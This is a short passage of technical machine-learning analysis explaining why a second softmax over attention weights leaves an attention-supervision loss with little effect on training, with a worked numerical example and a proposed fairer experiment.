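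The form of the loss probably explains why attention moved so little. The method applies a second softmax to the attention weights, which flattens them as it did the targets in Cui and colleagues' KL loss. Suppose 20 of a passage's 128 tokens are evidence, with equal target shares. Uniform attention gives a cross-entropy of 4.85. If all the attention is spread evenly over the evidence, each evidence token has a weight of 0.05, and the second softmax gives it only 1.05 times the share of a non-evidence token. The cross-entropy is then 4.81, so the total loss falls by only 0.002 at λ = 0.05. The attention loss can still influence training, because the main loss is zero for any example that already meets the margin.

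The expert marks are the most trustworthy labels for natural text among these studies, but this experiment provides little evidence about their value. A fairer test would remove the second softmax and add a retriever trained on randomly marked words.
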